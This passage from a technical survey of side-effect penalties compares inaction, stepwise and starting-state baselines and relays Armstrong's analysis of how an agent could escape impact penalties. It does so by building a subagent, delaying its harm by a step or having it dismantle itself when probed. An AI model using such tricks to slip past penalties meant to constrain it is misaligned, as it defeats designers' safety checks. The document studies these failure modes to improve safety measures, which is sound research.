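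F(present) > (1 − γ) · F(eaten)

With γ at 0.99, the agent interferes unless a task that needs the sushi gone is at least a hundred times as likely as one that needs it present. The threshold is this high because the agent can keep the sushi and still let the person eat it one step later, but it can never get the sushi back once the person has eaten it.

Adding a baseline removes the incentive to interfere in a deterministic world. For each possible future task, Krakovna and colleagues imagine a second agent that starts from the baseline state and heads for the same goal. If the real agent needs N steps and the imaginary one needs N′, the real agent's reward is γ^max(N, N′), because it has to wait until both have reached the goal. This can't be more than γ^N′, the reward for following the baseline policy. If the sushi is eaten by default, the imaginary agent never completes any task that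 needs it, so the real agent gains nothing by saving it.

The definition does not cover offsetting. Relative reachability with the inaction baseline passes the test in a deterministic world, yet it leads the agent in the Vase environment to rescue a vase and then destroy it. Filan pointed out on AXRP that the definition specifies which policy should be best when there is no task, but not how the other policies should rank. That ranking matters once a task gives the agent a reason to leave the default. Krakovna agreed and called the definition the best available attempt, not the final answer.

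A second difficulty is that the inaction baseline encourages interference in a random environment, though not in a deterministic one. Krakovna and colleagues consider a person who walks into a room and knocks over a vase 10% of the time. The agent should not prevent this, and should not break the vase itself in the other 90% of cases. Suppose the baseline state comes from a separate random draw. If the agent is idle, the vase is broken in the actual state and intact in the baseline 9% of the time, which gives an average truncated penalty of 0.045 per step. An agent that always blocks the person keeps the vase intact and gets no penalty. With the absolute difference, the average penalty is 0.09 for the idle agent and 0.05 for the one that blocks the person.

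Krakovna and colleagues suggest making chance events turn out the same way in the actual world and the comparison world. In a simulation, a number called the random seed fixes every chance event, so the designer can run the baseline policy with the seed from the actual episode. If the person was going to knock over the vase, it then breaks in the comparison world too. The researchers acknowledge it is unclear how to do this outside a simulation, since the real world has no seed to copy.

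Lindner and colleagues favour comparing the probabilities of outcomes instead of two courses of events, an approach that goes back to Armstrong and Levinstein. An idle agent leaves every probability unchanged and so receives no penalty. But an agent could block the person every time and break the vase itself one time in ten, leaving the probability that the vase breaks unchanged. Comparing probabilities would not penalise this, although the agent has both interfered and caused damage.

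### Closing the door behind you

In the 2019 version of their relative reachability paper, Krakovna and colleagues treated offsetting as a fault and preferred the stepwise baseline because it avoids offsetting. They changed their recommendation in 2020 because of an example in which people want the agent to offset. An agent has to open the front door to go to the shop. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase, so the agent should close the door on its way out, which means undoing its own earlier action.

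The inaction baseline gives the agent a reason to close the door after opening it. In the comparison world nobody opened the door, so the vase is whole. If the agent leaves the door open, it receives a penalty of 0.5 at every step after the vase falls. If it closes the door, it receives almost no penalty. With the stepwise baseline, the open door becomes part of the default as soon as the agent has opened it, so leaving it open adds no penalty. Inaction rollouts do add a penalty for opening the door, because they predict the broken vase, but the penalty is the same whether or not the agent closes the door afterwards. Similarly, the stepwise baseline gives a driver who has accelerated towards a red light no reason to brake.

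Krakovna and colleagues distinguish the two cases by whether the effect is part of the task. The agent opens the door only to get to the shop, and a draught in the house is not part of that errand, so the agent should close the door. Taking the vase off the belt is the task itself, so the agent should not put it back. The inaction baseline encourages offsetting in both cases, and the stepwise baseline encourages it in neither.

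Naiff and Goel think that some incentive for short-term offsetting is useful, and that even unwanted offsetting may do little harm if it happens quickly. Reversing a change from long ago is more dangerous, because people may have made decisions that depend on it. The inaction baseline doesn't distinguish between the two cases. Krakovna noted on AXRP that the comparison world also drifts further from the actual one the longer an agent operates, until it hardly seems relevant. After ten years of service, an agent would still be penalised for differences from a world in which it had done nothing for ten years.

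### Paying for states instead of events

Krakovna proposes keeping the inaction baseline and using the task reward to prevent the unwanted kind of offsetting. In the Vase environment, the agent gets its reward for an event, taking the vase off the belt. The designer could instead reward a state, for example by giving 1 point for every step on which the vase is intact. The agent would then lose future reward if it put the vase back. Krakovna argues that this division of labour is fair because, although a designer can't be expected to list everything the agent should not do, saying what counts as a finished task is part of saying what the agent should do.

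The original reward was faulty even without a penalty. Krakovna said on AXRP that in the first version of the environment, the agent kept putting the vase back on the belt and taking it off again to collect more reward. The fix was to arrange the grid so that the agent could not catch up with a vase it had put back. Krakovna called this "a bit of a hack" and had become less enthusiastic about the test case.

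Rewarding the agent for states works only if the reward per step exceeds the penalty per step. In the vase-and-door world, the penalty for a rescued vase is about 0.005β per step with the discounted truncated difference, so a reward of 1 point per step is enough for any β below about 200. With the absolute difference, the penalty is about 0.5β per step, so β has to stay below 2. A designer who wants a β above these limits has to raise the reward.

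Lindner and colleagues object that if such a reward is high enough to prevent offsetting, it may also make the agent pursue the finished state regardless of side effects. They add that many tasks have no distinct finished state, because the reward accumulates along the way. An agent that still receives reward after finishing the task also has a reason to avoid being switched off. Filan argued on AXRP that if an agent finds a cure for cancer, the patients live longer and do many things, and the designer can't write a reward for each of those consequences. The agent might try to reverse any consequence the designer leaves out, because it deviates from the baseline.

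Krakovna suggested restarting the inaction baseline when the agent completes its task. In the Vase environment, the comparison world would then start with the vase off the belt, so the agent would have no reason to put it back. On the trip to the shop, the baseline would not restart until the agent arrived, so the agent would still have a reason to close the door. Krakovna found this solution somewhat ad hoc.

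Lindner and colleagues propose using a causal graph, a diagram of which events bring about which others. The agent would have to leave alone whatever follows from reaching the goal, but could offset everything else. The vase's survival follows from the rescue, so the agent would have to leave the vase intact. The draught in the house does not follow from reaching the shop, so the agent could close the door. Lindner and colleagues say that extending this to tasks without a distinct goal is still an open problem.

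Another of Filan's examples is hard for both proposals. An agent builds a nuclear power plant that pollutes its surroundings, and people want the agent to clean up. The pollution follows from the finished plant, so under the causal rule the agent would have to leave it alone. If the baseline restarts when the plant is complete, the plant pollutes in the comparison world as well, so the agent has no reason to clean up. The cured patients and the pollution are both consequences of a completed task, and they differ only in whether people want them. Krakovna thought that handling such cases might require some information about human preferences.

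## Delayed effects under the stepwise inaction baseline

The stepwise baseline prevents unwanted offsetting because every comparison starts again from the state the agent has just left, but this also lets delayed damage go unpenalised. In an example from Krakovna's 2020 post as Vika, an agent drops a vase from a high-rise building. One step later the vase is falling but still whole, and it would also be whole if the agent had kept hold of it. By the time it reaches the ground, the comparison world also starts with a falling vase, so the vase breaks in both worlds and the agent incurs no penalty.

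Relative reachability closes part of this gap by itself, because it depends on which states the agent can reach from its current one. If no action can save a vase in mid-air, the agent can no longer reach any state with the vase back on its shelf, so it incurs a penalty as soon as it lets go. The measure misses harm that the agent could still prevent but doesn't. Suppose the agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt. It could take the vase off again, so without discounting it has lost nothing yet. When the last chance to save the vase passes, it also passes in the comparison world, so the agent incurs no penalty then either.

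### Inaction rollouts

Krakovna and colleagues detect such harm by comparing two inaction rollouts, one from the actual state and one from the baseline state. If the agent has just put a vase on the belt, the vase breaks in the first rollout and survives in the second.

Each rollout has to become a single number. Let V(s) be the value that the deviation measure assigns to state s, which for relative reachability is the reachability of some target state from s. The *rollout value* is

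RV(s) = (1 − γ) · Σ γ^k · V(state after k noops from s), summed over k = 0, 1, 2, …

The weights (1 − γ)γ^k add up to 1, so this is a weighted average over the whole predicted future, with earlier steps counting more. This γ is separate from the discount factor in the definition of reachability. The penalty has the same form as before, but uses rollout values instead of reachabilities.

Suppose the agent in the vase-and-door world puts the vase on the edge of a shelf, where the wind will knock it off two steps later unless somebody moves it. Reachability is undiscounted and γ is 0.99. In the baseline rollout the vase stays whole, so all four target states have a rollout value of 1. In the actual rollout the vase is whole for k = 0 and k = 1 and broken from then on, so the two target states with a whole vase have a rollout value of (1 − γ)(1 + γ), or about 0.02. Each of these two states loses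 about 0.98, and averaging over all four states gives a penalty of about 0.49. The agent incurs this penalty once, when it puts the vase down.

For a delay of m steps, the penalty is 0.5 · γ^m. Turner and colleagues use a simpler method that compares the two rollouts at only one future step. Krakovna and colleagues point out that this misses anything that happens after that step.

| Steps until the vase breaks | No rollouts | One comparison, five steps ahead | Rollout value, γ = 0.99 |
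|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.45 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 0.18 |

With the rollout value, a delayed breakage always adds to the penalty, but it adds less the later it happens. A designer who cares about delayed harm can move γ closer to 1, but then needs a model that predicts accurately over a longer period.

Rollouts also correct the stepwise penalty for an agent that breaks a vase one step before the wind would have broken it. Without rollouts, the penalty is 0.5, the same as if the vase would otherwise have lasted forever. Rollouts reduce it to about 0.005 because the agent broke the vase only one step early.

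The agent has to predict what a noop does in each state, but not what its other actions do. Randomness is harder to handle. Krakovna and colleagues computed their rollouts with a recursive method that assumes a deterministic world, so they had no stepwise results for a test environment that has an off switch and is not deterministic.

### The red light

A rollout predicts what happens if the agent does nothing more. If the agent will act again, the prediction may be wrong, and the agent is then penalised for harm it could still prevent.

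In an example from Vika's post, an agent has to drive along a straight road from A to B and gets its reward at B. Once the agent accelerates, the car keeps moving at constant speed without further action. There is a red light ahead, and a pedestrian is crossing. The agent should accelerate, stop at the light, and accelerate again when the pedestrian has crossed.

Suppose that hitting the pedestrian produces a deviation of 0.5, reachability is undiscounted, and the collision comes one noop after the agent accelerates. The penalties are then roughly as follows:

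| What the agent does | Stepwise with rollouts, truncated | Stepwise with rollouts, absolute | Inaction baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| stays parked | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| runs the red light | 0.5 once | 0.5 once | 0.5 at every step after the collision |
| stops, then drives on | 0.5 once | 1.0 in total | 0 |

Under the stepwise baseline, the agent is penalised when it accelerates, because the rollout from the moving car ends in a collision. Once the car is moving, the collision is the default, so running the light adds no further penalty. Stopping adds none either under the truncated difference, but it takes time. Under the absolute difference, stopping also adds another 0.5 to the penalty, because the agent has changed the default by saving somebody's life.

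No value of β makes the agent drive off and then stop at the light, because the penalty for setting off is the same whether or not it stops later. If reaching B is worth 50 points and β is 10, the penalty for accelerating is about 5 points, so the agent drives off and runs the light. If β is 200, the penalty is about 99 points, so the agent never leaves A. The open front door example that Krakovna and colleagues used in 2020 has the same structure.

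The agent could avoid the penalty by changing what happens while it does nothing. If it first switches on an automatic brake, the rollout from the moving car ends with the car stopped safely at the light. That would be welcome here. But a second agent built by the first would also keep acting during the noops, and people disagree about what rollouts do in that case.

Stuart Armstrong commented that the pedestrian example shows that an impact measure needs to include some knowledge of what things mean, since killing a pedestrian is bad and making a pigeon fly off the road is fine. Krakovna replied that the example is about the baseline, which should give the agent a reason to undo any delayed effect, on a pedestrian or a pigeon. The deviation measure then has to give the pedestrian more weight, and reachability does, because killing a pedestrian eliminates more options than startling a pigeon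 does. This answers Armstrong's objection to the example, but not his general point about meaning. Koen Holtman asked in the same thread whether counting lost options could reproduce people's views on the relative value of humans, cats and pigeons. Krakovna agreed that some knowledge of meaning is probably unavoidable, and suggested that agents might learn it by observing how people have arranged the world.

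### When doing nothing means a crash

On a winding road, doing nothing leads to a crash at the next bend, so an agent that spills coffee in the car may incur no penalty. Rollouts make this problem worse. Suppose the car is on a straight stretch, ten steps from the next bend. Without rollouts, the agent incurs the full penalty for spilling the coffee, because the cup would still be upright after one noop. With rollouts, the coffee is also lost in the comparison world ten steps later, when the car leaves the road, so at γ = 0.99 the penalty falls to about a tenth of its full size.

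Steering has the opposite problem if the designer uses the absolute difference. At every bend the agent turns the wheel and the comparison agent crashes, so the agent is penalised for not crashing. If a crash is a deviation of 0.5, the total penalty over twenty bends is 10 without rollouts. With rollouts and bends ten steps apart, the penalty is only about 0.05 per bend, because the predicted crash is just postponed to the next bend. Truncation removes these penalties, since avoiding a crash only adds to what the agent can reach, but it doesn't fix the problem in the coffee example.

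Lindner and colleagues describe a similar difficulty in any environment that is very sensitive to ordinary actions. If moving around eventually changes the weather, then every movement leads to a very different world from the one in which the agent stood still. The agent does nothing if the penalty weight is large, but if the weight is small enough to let it act, the penalty may no longer prevent real damage, because it doesn't distinguish a hurricane from a harmless change in the weather. They expect the problem to grow as the agent gets better at predicting, which is awkward for rollouts because they depend on that ability. Describing the world in coarser terms helps only partly, since a coarse description would still include the weather.

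Krakovna had proposed the stepwise baseline as the natural way to measure one agent's impact on a person. In an online exchange with her, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected that this compares every driver with one who has lost consciousness at the wheel, so ordinary drivers have a huge impact on everybody around them just by continuing to drive. Shah suggested comparing drivers' behaviour with what people expected of them. Normal driving would then have almost no impact, while losing consciousness would have a large one.

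Krakovna accepted that the stepwise version has problems and pointed to the inaction baseline, under which the other driver never left the garage. Shah answered that the roads in that comparison world are always empty, so everyone constantly suffers the impact of not being able to drive at 120 miles an hour. It is also unclear when a person's inaction should begin, whereas in reinforcement learning the start of the episode is an obvious choice. Krakovna worried that Shah's alternative relied on expectations, which are subjective, hard to elicit and sometimes inconsistent, as when somebody is surprised by a friend's behaviour but also thinks they should have seen it coming. Shah agreed that there was no clear way to turn this baseline into code, and said he had meant it to explain what people find impactful, not to serve as a penalty that prevents catastrophes.

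Another possible default is to hand over control. Marklund and colleagues mention a 2021 proposal by Kosoy for agents that can delegate to a human at any step. Its reference point is the expected performance of an agent that always delegates. Kosoy uses this as a standard of performance, but an impact penalty could borrow the idea when a competent driver is available to take over. It would not help when the agent is driving because nobody else can.

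### Why one baseline cannot do both

The winding road might only need a better noop. Krakovna's argument against the stepwise baseline is more serious because it applies even if doing nothing is perfectly safe at the start. It has two premises:

1. Under the stepwise baseline, an agent never lowers its penalty by undoing an effect it has already set in motion.
2. Some tasks require an action that will do harm later unless the agent undoes its effect.

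The stepwise penalty therefore gives the agent no reason to prevent the harm in those tasks. Restarting the baseline at each step keeps the agent from putting the rescued vase back on the belt, but it also removes the agent's reason to stop at the light.

The first premise holds because the effect is already part of the default, and the lowest possible penalty is zero. If a designer let the penalty go negative, the agent would get credit for leaving the world better than the default, which would give it a reason to brake. But it would also get credit for taking the sushi away from the customer, since an uneaten dish leaves more states reachable. The change would therefore bring back the interference that the baseline was supposed to prevent.

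The second premise depends partly on what counts as one action. If "go out and shut the door" were a single action, the stepwise comparison would begin with the door closed, and the agent would have a reason to choose that action over "go out and leave the door open". But the agent can't fit driving off, waiting for a pedestrian and driving on into one short step. If the designer makes the steps long enough to contain the whole trip, the baseline branches off only once, at the beginning, which makes it the same as the inaction baseline.

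The argument succeeds, but it applies only to the penalty. The task reward could still make the agent stop, for instance if the designer subtracts points for hitting people, though a general penalty was supposed to make listing such harms unnecessary.

### Resetting less often

Krakovna's preferred solution, the inaction baseline with a reward for completed states, gives the agent a reason to stop at the light because the comparison car stays parked. The inaction baseline needs rollouts only to penalise harm that occurs after the episode ends, because its comparison world is still running when any earlier harm occurs. If the episode ends when the agent reaches the shop, and the vase at home falls ten steps later, a penalty without a final rollout never counts the broken vase.

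Krakovna's post makes the alternative of restarting the inaction baseline more precise. The baseline restarts each time the agent receives a reward, and the agent is compared with one that does nothing from then on. A summary of the post for the Alignment Newsletter at first described the baseline as the last rewarded state itself. Krakovna corrected this, because a fixed state would be a new version of the starting-state baseline and would give the agent the same incentive to interfere.

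The proposal also needs rollouts at each restart and at the end of the episode. Suppose the agent collects its reward at the shop with the front door still open and the vase due to fall ten steps later. The restart will make the open door part of the default, so the rollout has to count the damage now. With the numbers used above, the agent incurs a penalty of about 0.45 if it left the door open and almost none if it closed it. The stepwise baseline also uses a rollout, but does so immediately after the agent opens the door, before the agent can close it.

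This works only if rewards are rare. Krakovna assumes they are, and that the designer has added no intermediate rewards to guide learning. If the agent earns a little for every metre it drives, the baseline restarts as soon as the car moves, and the agent again has no reason to stop for the pedestrian. For the same reason, a designer can't simply combine the two remedies. A reward of 1 point for every step on which the rescued vase is whole would restart the baseline at every step, making it the stepwise baseline again.

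Krakovna also suggests two versions of the inaction baseline that don't require the agent to keep track of time. In the first, the designer runs the comparison world from the start and picks one of its states at random as the baseline for the whole episode. This is simple, but it brings back some interference. If the wind breaks a vase at step 3 of a 20-step episode and each step is equally likely to be picked, the baseline has a whole vase one time in ten. In those cases, an idle agent incurs 18 penalties of 0.5. Its average total penalty is 0.9, compared with 9 under the starting-state baseline and 0 under the ordinary inaction baseline. With truncation, an agent that saves the vase still does better than an idle one, though by much less than under the starting-state baseline.

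The second version applies a single penalty at the start, comparing what would happen if the agent followed its policy with what would happen if it did nothing. A commenter asked how this would make learning easier, since the penalty depends on everything the agent will do. Krakovna answered that one could choose a random number N, simulate N steps of each course, and compare the resulting states. In the red-light example, this gives the right incentive because the simulation includes the agent's decision to stop. But it requires a complete model of the environment, whereas inaction rollouts require only a model of the noop.

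None of these proposals has displaced the others. On AXRP in 2021, Krakovna was confident that the stepwise baseline was the wrong choice but had no good answer about which baseline was right, and she hoped others would work on the question.

### Stepwise comparisons since 2025

Researchers still use stepwise comparisons. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (Tong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses the stepwise baseline in a gridworld based on a Chinese story, in which the young Sima Guang smashes a water vat to save a child who has fallen in. The agent earns 1 point for reaching a goal and loses 0.01 per step. It can smash vats in its way, and the task reward includes no penalty for doing so and no bonus for rescuing anyone.

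Tong and colleagues use a penalty similar to the attainable utility penalty. The agent learns how well it could do on a set of randomly generated reward functions. At each step, the penalty is the average loss across these functions from its chosen action compared with a noop in the same state, ignoring gains. Tong and colleagues prefer the stepwise baseline for the same reasons as Turner and colleagues.

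In the basic environment, where nobody is trapped, adding the penalty to the task reward raised the share of vats left unbroken from 0.038 to 0.995. In a harder layout, the share rose only from 0.499 to 0.666. When there was a person in the vat, an agent with only the task reward rescued them 98.7% of the time, because the vat was on its shortest path. Adding the penalty reduced the rescue rate to 0.3%, because the agent treated the vat as something to preserve and leaving the person inside was the default. A further reward, based on how the agent's action would affect its estimate of the person's prospects, raised the rate to 99.8%.

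Two papers from 2026 also compare actions from the same state, though neither uses relative reachability. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* makes this comparison in coding tasks and text-based games, using scores from several overseers instead of the agent's own prospects. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* subtracts a multiple of a *harm rate*, which measures the harm of the chosen action relative to a reference action. The designer can specify the reference action or take it from a baseline policy. One motivating example is surgery on early-stage patients, who may suffer complications that a less invasive treatment would have avoided.

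The vat experiments are good evidence that a stepwise penalty can prevent immediate, irreversible damage. They don't test Krakovna's objection, because a vat breaks in the same step that the agent smashes it, and the trapped person never moves. Tong and colleagues don't use inaction rollouts, and this environment doesn't require them. A better test would use a vat that the agent has to crack to get past, and that bursts several steps later unless the agent goes back to mend it.

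## Whether building a subagent is penalised under each baseline

In February 2020 Stuart Armstrong, co-author of the 2017 paper on low-impact AI, argued in a series of LessWrong posts that an agent can avoid several side-effect penalties by building a *subagent*, a second agent that pursues the first one's task reward. Like an automatic brake, the subagent keeps working while the agent that started it does nothing, so the first agent takes only the noop from then on. Under the stepwise baseline, taking the noop incurs no penalty, so the subagent can do the task in any way without causing one.

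Armstrong's first example in *Appendix* uses the attainable utility penalty. A robot in a very long corridor gets its reward when a robot presses a blue button far away. Alcoves along the corridor contain glowing squares, and a robot that steps on one gains the power to teleport anywhere, which represents becoming dangerously strong. To discourage this, the designer adds one auxiliary reward, for standing on a red button that a robot can reach only by teleporting. Any step towards or away from the nearest glowing square is penalised because it changes how soon the robot could collect the auxiliary reward. If the penalty is weighted heavily enough, the robot zigzags down the corridor, always staying two moves from a glowing square.

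If parts for a second robot are nearby, the agent can stay two moves from a teleporter while it builds a subagent. Walking to the teleporter remains its quickest way to the red button, so the penalty stays at zero. The agent then does nothing forever, while the subagent walks to the teleporter and uses it to reach the blue button. This takes the subagent about three turns, so building is the better option if the walk would take more than three turns longer than the construction.

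### Armstrong's first table

The example answers three questions at once, and they can come apart. Does the agent incur a penalty for building the subagent? Does it incur one for what the subagent does afterwards? And does it come out ahead by building? Armstrong's first summary had only two columns, so the incentive column combines the last two questions:

| Measure | Can the agent build a subagent without triggering the penalty? | Does it have an incentive to? |
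|---|---|---|
| Twenty billion questions | Yes | No |
| Relative reachability | Yes | Depends on baseline |
| Attainable utility | Probably | Yes |

Armstrong offered these as general tendencies, since each measure can apply to many different setups.

*Twenty billion questions* is the oldest of the three measures. Armstrong and Levinstein proposed describing the world by millions or even billions of variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. Two worlds in which every variable has the same value belong to the same cell, and the penalty is the largest difference that the AI makes to the probability of any cell:

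penalty = max over cells V of |P(V given that the AI is switched on) − P(V given that it never was)|

The AI estimates the probabilities itself, so nobody has to measure the variables. The hope is that no machine could gain great power without disturbing some of them.

A subagent that is still in its maker's box has changed none of these variables, so building it incurs no penalty. Once it acts, the variables change as they would if the first agent had acted. Suppose the only variable is whether the vase is whole, and the vase would certainly have survived without the AI. If the vase then certainly breaks, the penalty is 1 whether the agent or the subagent broke it, so the agent gains nothing by delegating. Armstrong mentions one exception, a subagent built so far away that its actions don't affect the variables, but the agent would have the same reason to go there itself.

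Attainable utility gets "probably" in the first column because a subagent usually makes its builder more powerful, which the measure penalises. But the agent needs only one design that avoids the penalty, and *In theory* describes one. Suppose the agent can build the subagent in a single action, and the subagent can see what policy the agent is following. The agent programs the subagent to dismantle itself immediately if the agent starts to pursue an auxiliary reward. The penalty depends on how well the agent could do if it pursued that reward from now on. The subagent would then be gone, so the agent could do exactly as well as if it had never built one, and the penalty is zero. In fact the agent never pursues the auxiliary reward, so the subagent survives and works on the task.

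In practice, building a subagent takes many actions, and any of them could add to the agent's power. For example, the agent might still be able to reprogram a nearly finished machine. Armstrong proposes that the agent settle the subagent's policy first and then build the machine around it. He concedes that this is the part of the argument most open to criticism. The case for "probably" is that the trick works in some setups and nobody has shown that it must fail in others, so a superintelligent agent would likely find a way. That worry seems reasonable, but it is weaker than a proof, because the trick may lack an impossibility proof only because nobody has tried to write one.

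Relative reachability makes it easier to build a subagent, because its truncated penalty applies only when the agent loses access to states. Assembling a machine from spare parts normally makes no state unreachable, however powerful the machine is.

### What has to be left out of the states

Armstrong makes this claim on the condition that the states don't include specific information about the agent or any subagents. The vase-and-door world meets this condition, since its state is "vase intact, door closed" both before and after the agent builds a subagent. The actual state and the baseline state are the same, so the penalty is zero. The agents of Krakovna and colleagues estimated reachability from the states and transitions they had already encountered. A subagent missing from the state description can't affect such an agent's estimates when the agent builds it.

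If the description also records whether a subagent exists, there are eight states instead of four. If the agent can take the subagent apart at any time, before the subagent has done any harm, all eight states are still reachable, and the penalty for building it is still zero without discounting. With γ at 0.99, the four states without a subagent are one step further away than before, which gives a penalty of about 0.005.

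If the agent can never get rid of the subagent, the four states without one become unreachable, and the penalty is 4/8, or 0.5. This equals the penalty for breaking the vase, and it applies even if the subagent never touches anything. So with the subagent included in the description, building it is penalised only when the agent can't reverse it. The agent can avoid the penalty by building a subagent it can take apart, for example by using screws instead of glue.

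Under the stepwise baseline, building even the permanent subagent may reduce the agent's total penalty. The agent is penalised 0.5 once, for building the subagent, and receives no further penalty because it then does nothing. Breaking two vases itself would incur a penalty of 0.75, so building the subagent incurs a smaller penalty if two or more vases are to be broken.

Deciding what counts as a subagent is also difficult. *In theory* leaves subagents out of the states because they are hard to detect. The thing the agent sets in motion need not have a brain. *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* gives the example of a boulder that rolls along the right path, and it is difficult to say what distinguishes a boulder whose path is fixed by its momentum from a robot whose path is fixed by its programming. Naiff and Goel add that the agent might persuade a human to do the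 work instead of building a subagent.

A designer could include every physical fact in the state, so that the assembled machine appears there without anyone having to call it a subagent. But then every movement of the agent's arm also changes the state, and some ordinary effects of running the agent, like its energy use, are irreversible. Armstrong and Levinstein had a similar problem when choosing variables. They had to exclude the AI's own electricity consumption, because switching the AI on is bound to change it, though they could use the whole county's consumption if the AI's share is too small to notice against normal variation. A designer who leaves out facts about the agent so that it can act at all is likely to leave out the facts that would show the subagent as well.

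The penalty also depends on how the agent works out what it can reach. Even if the four listed states don't mention the subagent, an agent with a good model of the world will predict that the subagent is about to break the vase. If the agent can still stop it, all four states remain reachable and building the subagent isn't penalised. If nothing can stop the subagent and it will break the vase at the next step, the agent can no longer reach "vase intact, door open", because the vase would break while the agent was opening the door. "Vase intact, door closed" still counts as reachable because the agent is already in that state. The agent has therefore lost one state in four, which gives a penalty of 0.25. In a world with many more reversible details than one door, the penalty would be close to 0.5.

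Building an unstoppable subagent is penalised, as with the vase in mid-air. The agent avoids the penalty if it builds a subagent that it could stop but doesn't. Adding an off switch would therefore remove the penalty for building the subagent, and under the stepwise baseline the penalty would then give the agent no reason to press the switch.

### Ten steps with a subagent

Suppose an episode in the vase-and-door world lasts ten steps. At step 1 the agent builds a subagent and switches it on, and the agent does nothing for the rest of the episode. At step 2 the subagent breaks the vase on its way to the reward. Nobody else would have broken the vase. Reachability is undiscounted, the states don't include the subagent, and the agent could have stopped the subagent. The last column gives the penalty the agent would get if it instead did nothing at step 1 and broke the vase itself at step 2.

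| Baseline | Step 1 | Each step from 2 to 10 | Total with a subagent | Total if the agent breaks the vase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting-state | 0 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Inaction | 0 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Stepwise inaction, no rollouts | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

Under the inaction baseline, nobody built a subagent in the comparison world, so the vase is whole there. In the actual world the vase is broken, and the agent can't repair it no matter who broke it. This difference adds 0.5 at each of nine steps, for a total of 4.5. With β at 10, the penalty is 45 points, the same as if the agent had broken the vase with its own arm.

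Under the stepwise baseline, the comparison at step 2 starts from the end of step 1, when the vase is whole and the subagent is already running. In both worlds the agent takes the noop and the subagent walks into the vase, so the two states are identical and stay identical for the rest of the episode. *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* concludes that, in general, only the penalties leading up to the subagent's creation matter under this baseline. Here those penalties are zero, so the agent loses 5 fewer points than it would by breaking the vase itself.

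If the subagent broke the vase in the same step that the agent switched it on, the comparison world would contain no running subagent, and the agent would incur the full 0.5 penalty. Without rollouts, a one-step delay avoids this. The same post describes a similar construction aimed at attainable utility, in which the agent programs its subagent to do nothing for the first two turns and to act without restriction after that.

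The starting-state baseline gives 4.5 as well, but only because it penalises damage from any source. It also gives the agent a new reason to build a subagent, since an agent that can't reach its goal and guard the sushi at the same time could build a second robot to guard it.

The baseline may also change what the subagent does. In the comments on *Appendix*, Armstrong explains that the subagent has the same goal as the first agent, to maximise the task reward minus the first agent's penalty. Suppose the shortcut through the vase is worth 1 point more than the detour, as in the earlier example. Under the inaction baseline, the first agent's penalty for a broken vase is 45 points, so a subagent with this goal takes the detour. Under the stepwise baseline, the first agent's penalty is zero whatever happens to the vase, so the same subagent takes the shortcut. The 4.5 in the table is therefore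 the penalty for building a careless subagent, and the inaction baseline gives the agent a reason to build a careful one.

### When building pays

None of this shows that the agent will build a subagent. A commenter on *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, Armstrong's follow-up post, pointed out that the argument assumes the agent benefits from building one. Armstrong answered that the agent only has to benefit on balance, counting the task reward and the penalty together. A penalty is meant to constrain the agent, so taking a few turns to neutralise it should generally be worthwhile.

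The benefit of building a subagent depends on what the agent would do without one. With β at 10, an agent working alone would walk round the vase and lose 1 point. Under the stepwise baseline, a subagent can take the shortcut, so building one saves at most 1 point, and the agent won't build one if doing so loses more than that. The omelette task has no such detour. An agent working alone earns 50 points and incurs a penalty of 5, so a subagent is worth building if doing so loses less than 5 points.

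With β at 200, the agent on its own would make no omelette and earn nothing. If it can build a subagent for less than 50 points, it will do so and get the omelette. Raising β is the obvious precaution when a designer is unsure how much damage an agent might do, but under the stepwise baseline it also increases what the agent can gain by building a subagent, up to the full value of the task.

Building a subagent may itself be penalised. *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* acknowledges that construction may use up resources, or that the agent may build the subagent in a place that blocks its own path. But almost anything useful the agent does will trigger some penalty, so a subagent only has to bring the total below the penalty for doing the task directly. Armstrong agreed in the comments on the follow-up that building will never incur a lower penalty than doing nothing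 for ever. However, a designer who wants any work done will set the task reward and β so that doing nothing for ever is not the best choice.

The agent must also receive the reward for the subagent's work. In the corridor example it does, because the reward comes when any robot is on the blue button. Armstrong confirmed this to a reader and added that if the agent had to be on the button itself, the subagent could carry it there. A designer could avoid the problem by rewarding only the agent's own movements, since an agent that takes the noop would then earn nothing. That would be odd for a task such as moving a box across a room, where people want the box to arrive.

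### Separating the baseline from the measure

Krakovna replied that Armstrong's first table partly conflated the effects of the baseline with those of the deviation measure. For example, Armstrong and Levinstein had defined twenty billion questions with a form of inaction baseline, whereas Turner and colleagues had recommended the stepwise baseline for attainable utility. So one measure looked safe and the other vulnerable partly because their baselines differed. Only the entry for relative reachability, which Krakovna and colleagues had tested with several baselines, mentioned the baseline.

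Krakovna predicted that twenty billion questions would have the subagent problem too if it used the stepwise baseline, and that attainable utility would avoid the problem if it used the inaction baseline. She also wondered whether the stepwise baseline was the only cause, or whether measures based on what the agent can reach contributed.

Armstrong's follow-up confirmed the first prediction with an argument that applies to any deviation measure that gives zero for identical states, whether it counts reachable states, attainable rewards or something else. Once the subagent is running, the agent takes only the noop, so in a deterministic world the actual state and the stepwise baseline state are the same and there is no penalty. In the vase example, the "twenty billion questions" measure gives a penalty of 1 at every step from step 2 when the baseline is a world where the AI was never switched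 on, and 0 when the baseline is stepwise. The only restriction on the subagent is that it must leave the agent able to keep taking the noop.

*Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* finds that, with the inaction baseline, a subagent makes no difference to *non-indexical* measures, which depend on the state of the world and not on what one particular agent could do. In twenty billion questions, one such measure, the baseline state doesn't depend on anything the agent has done, and a changed variable counts the same whether the agent or a subagent changed it.

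Naiff and Goel restated these results in 2023 without mentioning the baseline. They wrote that subagents don't directly break reachability-based measures, and that for twenty billion questions it doesn't matter whether the agent creates a subagent. Both statements hold under the inaction baseline. Under the stepwise baseline without rollouts, the 10-step example contradicts the first, and Armstrong's general argument contradicts the second.

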